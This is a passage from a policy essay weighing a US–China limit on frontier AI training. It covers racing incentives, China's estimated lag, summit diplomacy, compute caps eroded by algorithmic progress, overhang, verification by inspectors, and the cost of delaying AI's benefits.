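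They then change two of the numbers. They lower the result when both race from 2 to 1, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war. If AI could find submarines that carry nuclear missiles, a country might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would have to react faster to ambiguous warnings. Making AI obedient would not remove this danger.

They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring domination. A rival could steal the leading model, train its own on that model's answers, or sabotage the leader's data centers. A country now gains by racing only if it expects its rival to race.

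The numbers only rank the outcomes, so the conclusion depends on the tie at 3. If racing alone were worth 3.1, the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that governments can change the results through inspections and sanctions, and that a country that races gives its rival a reason to race too. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race.

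They also consider deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. This might slow both sides for a while, but better methods would eventually make large data centers unnecessary. Deterrence could also start a war if one government mistook an ordinary data center for a dangerous one and fired missiles at it. They therefore prefer an agreement that lets each side check whether the other is complying.

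### How far behind China is

If only American companies had to stop, China could take the lead, and how soon would depend partly on how far behind it is. Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry*.

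In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a ranking of text models. Although Anthropic had released a stronger model, Fable 5, in June, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's output).

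Other reports give the gap as a percentage. *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026) put it at 2.7 percent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3 percent. These figures can be consistent with a gap of several months, because a difference of a few points between good models may take that long to close. About seven months is a reasonable estimate of the lag for released models, but nobody outside the companies can compare their internal models.

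Suppose American companies stopped with a seven-month lead and Chinese companies continued at their usual speed. China would catch up after seven months and be five months ahead after a year. But Chinese developers would probably slow down, because they would no longer have new American models to learn from. At half their usual speed, they would need 14 months to catch up. In either case, America would still be ahead after a six-month pause but behind after a two-year one. The objection that China would overtake America is strong against a long pause by America alone and much weaker against a short one, and it does not apply to a limit that both countries observe.

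### What Beijing has said

China has neither offered to limit training nor ruled it out. On 14 September 2026, two days after the American chief executives called for a slower pace, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo was more conciliatory the next day, when he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and for the United Nations to be the main forum, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

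Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September and agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they also agreed to a channel for handling AI incidents. Xi wanted AI to stay "under human control", but *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the meeting produced nothing binding. As of mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

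The US and Chinese presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", though the United States had tightened its chip export controls just beforehand (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). A channel for warnings could be useful in an emergency, but it does not slow training.

The evidence on whether China is racing is mixed. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after the 2025 statement calling for a ban. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote a 2025 study that found no evidence in China's public rhetoric or spending that it was racing to build human-level AI. Either the United States or China could test the other by offering a limit that both could check. Trump seems unlikely to make such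 an offer, given his September speech at the United Nations.

### How quickly a fixed cap wears out

Even if both countries accepted a cap on training compute, better methods and data would keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose the cap is 10^25 operations and the compute needed falls threefold a year. After one year, a developer could legally match a model that used to take 3 × 10^25 operations to train, and after two years, one that used to take 9 × 10^25. To hold capability steady, the regulator would have to cut the cap to about 1.1 × 10^24 by then.

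The rate at which the compute needed for a given performance falls is very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, in which the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives three to six.

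Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a higher current estimate, about tenfold a year, which also covers the later stages of training. The author is 80 percent confident that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold, but admits that the guess could change from day to day.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a fixed cap allows after two years | Where a cap of 10^25 must be after two years to hold capability steady |
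|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 times as much | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 9 times as much | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 100 times as much | 10^23 |
| 50-fold | 2,500 times as much | 4 × 10^21 |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate, 16 to 60 times a year. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developers used far more compute than they needed, which makes later models look very efficient by comparison. The high estimate may still matter to regulators, who need to know how soon someone could match an existing model with less compute.

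The price of using a finished model to get a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year, but that decline also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the fall in prices at five- to tenfold a year and attributed only about threefold to better algorithms. If the true rate for training is near threefold, using the 13-fold figure would greatly exaggerate how quickly a cap on training loses its effect.

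A cap might also slow the improvements in training methods that make it less effective, because some methods help more in larger training runs. In a comparison described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a training run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which progress eventually stops unless compute grows. It also warns that researchers limited to small training runs might get much better at using them.

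*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that most progress at the frontier came from more compute, while the compute required for more modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period studied. A cap on training compute may therefore slow the leading models considerably but do little to stop everyone else from matching abilities those models already have.

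### Whether progress would jump when the limit ends

Critics of a pause also worry about overhang, meaning progress in hardware and methods that builds up while developers cannot use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If companies kept buying chips at that rate during a two-year pause, they could then train models with 16 times as much compute. If methods also became nine times as efficient, this would be equivalent to 144 times as much compute.

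Without a pause, the industry would have made the same gain over those two years. So an overhang doesn't by itself take AI further than it would have gone, but it could bring the gain all at once. Researchers would then miss the intermediate models, in which they might have found a problem while it was still small.

A cap that erodes as methods improve leaves a smaller overhang when it ends. If the cap stays at 10^25 operations, developers can use the ninefold improvement in methods during the pause, leaving a 16-fold jump afterwards. If regulators keep lowering the cap to hold capability steady, the whole 144-fold jump comes after the pause. Both estimates may be too high, because companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not use them for larger training runs.

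Governments could avoid most of the jump by raising the cap gradually. Doubling it every three months would spread a 16-fold increase over a year, and regulators could stop if a model showed dangerous behavior. They would have to resist companies that had waited years to use their chips. A bigger backlog would also make ending the pause more frightening, so governments might keep extending it.

### Safety research and state power during a pause

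Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, included overhang in a broader argument against pausing, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She thought that a worldwide pause was unlikely, and that if governments did impose one, the powers needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny.

Belrose also expected a pause to cause a "winter" for alignment research, in which false but plausible ideas would become orthodoxy because researchers had no new evidence to test them against. This objection was stronger in 2023. Even Amodei, who now wants more time, has said that year's models were too weak for a pause to be useful. Researchers now have far more capable models to study, and could keep studying them if the law limited only new training.

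Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that fast development itself reduces how much researchers learn. If developers replace their models twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each one. Tests for dangerous abilities are also much less useful if nobody can stop development when a model fails them. But extra time is valuable only if people use it for safety research, and a company barred from training might use it to prepare its next large training run.

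Some of Belrose's critics saw a pause as a stopgap until governments agreed on international rules. Belrose replied that calling it a stopgap did not guarantee an agreement. A reader responding to her essay thought the central question was whether other countries would join. If they refused, supporters of a pause could lose their influence over the technology without removing the danger.

Her warning about tyranny is more plausible for a long pause than for a short one. Governments already control nuclear material without running police states, and large data centers are not obviously harder to control. But as training methods improve, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. If an ordinary gaming computer were ever enough to train a dangerous model, enforcing the limit could mean watching almost everyone.

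### What inspectors could see

A limit on training is easier to check than a limit on using AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett, who works at MIRI, describes an agreement in which countries would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, and ban training runs above a threshold.

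Satellite images and electricity records can help reveal large sites, and a few factories make almost all of the most advanced chips. Inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing. Ideally, devices on or near the chips would distinguish training from ordinary use without exposing company secrets. Such devices are still mostly prototypes, and a government might find a way to make them give false readings. The crudest solution would be to disconnect the chips and let inspectors from the rival country confirm it, but then nobody could use them.

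Hidden chips become more of a problem as training requires less computation. If 1,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 percent of that speed, they need about 289 days to complete a training run of 10^25 operations. If better methods cut the computation needed to a third each year, the same chips could produce an equally capable model two years later in about 32 days. An inspection system that could safely miss 1,000 chips at first might not be able to safely miss 200 by then.

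The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their deep distrust. This precedent is encouraging, but a trained model, unlike a missile, is a file that anyone with access can copy. Chinese and Western scholars have begun to work on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the United States and China could check each other's commitments.

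### Why waiting makes restraint harder

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to limit AI before they decide to use it. He lists 15 developments that would make a limit harder to impose, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. He considers four of them reversible, and these are mostly political, such as the influence of AI companies or a refusal to allow inspections. He considers five technical developments almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new ways of building AI, the creation of a dangerous model, its release, and the release of AI that can survive without human help.

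A late change in public opinion can still be useful, but a published model is permanent. The leading open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on a small portable drive, so even a company that really did delete a dangerous model could not prove that no copies remained. Once a model can do AI research, it can keep improving methods without any large training run.

Some of the time available to act may already have passed. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help develop a catastrophic one, and the leading models already speed up AI research. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the leading closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. If that gap persists, governments may have only a few months to act after a dangerous ability appears before it spreads to the public.

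Waiting has some advantages, because monitoring technology will improve and a serious accident could make inspections acceptable to governments that refuse them now. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such intrusive checks today. For now, he proposes the more modest steps of tracking chips, building location checks into new ones, and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware. Governments could take these steps without deciding whether to stop training, and they would cost much less than a pause. They would also give governments more power over a general-purpose technology, so people who share Belrose's worry about tyranny would want strict limits on how officials could use that power.

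### What people would give up

Delay would also postpone the possible benefits of human-level AI that does what people intend, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say include faster economic growth, cures for diseases and treatments for aging.

A rough calculation shows how to weigh a delay in AI's benefits against a lower risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a limit on training delayed it by two years, the delay would lead to 12 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the limit would save that many lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.15 percentage points.

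That reduction is small, but the limit still has to achieve it. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20 percent could oppose a limit because they expect China to ignore it or an overhang to make the danger worse, while someone who puts the risk at 1 percent could support a limit they expect to halve it. The calculation also leaves out poverty, future generations and dangers short of extinction, and its assumption about prevented deaths is a guess.

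The loss would be smaller if people could keep using existing models, as Barnett recommends. Those models would also become cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, even if nobody trained a better model. Many benefits of today's AI abilities would therefore still spread.

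But better algorithms account for most of that fall in cost, so a long-lasting limit would probably have to restrict algorithm research too. Better hardware alone cuts the cost by a factor of about 1.5 a year, so the same task would still cost about $88 million after six years. Governments could exempt research that makes existing models cheaper to run, but some of it would also help people train new ones.
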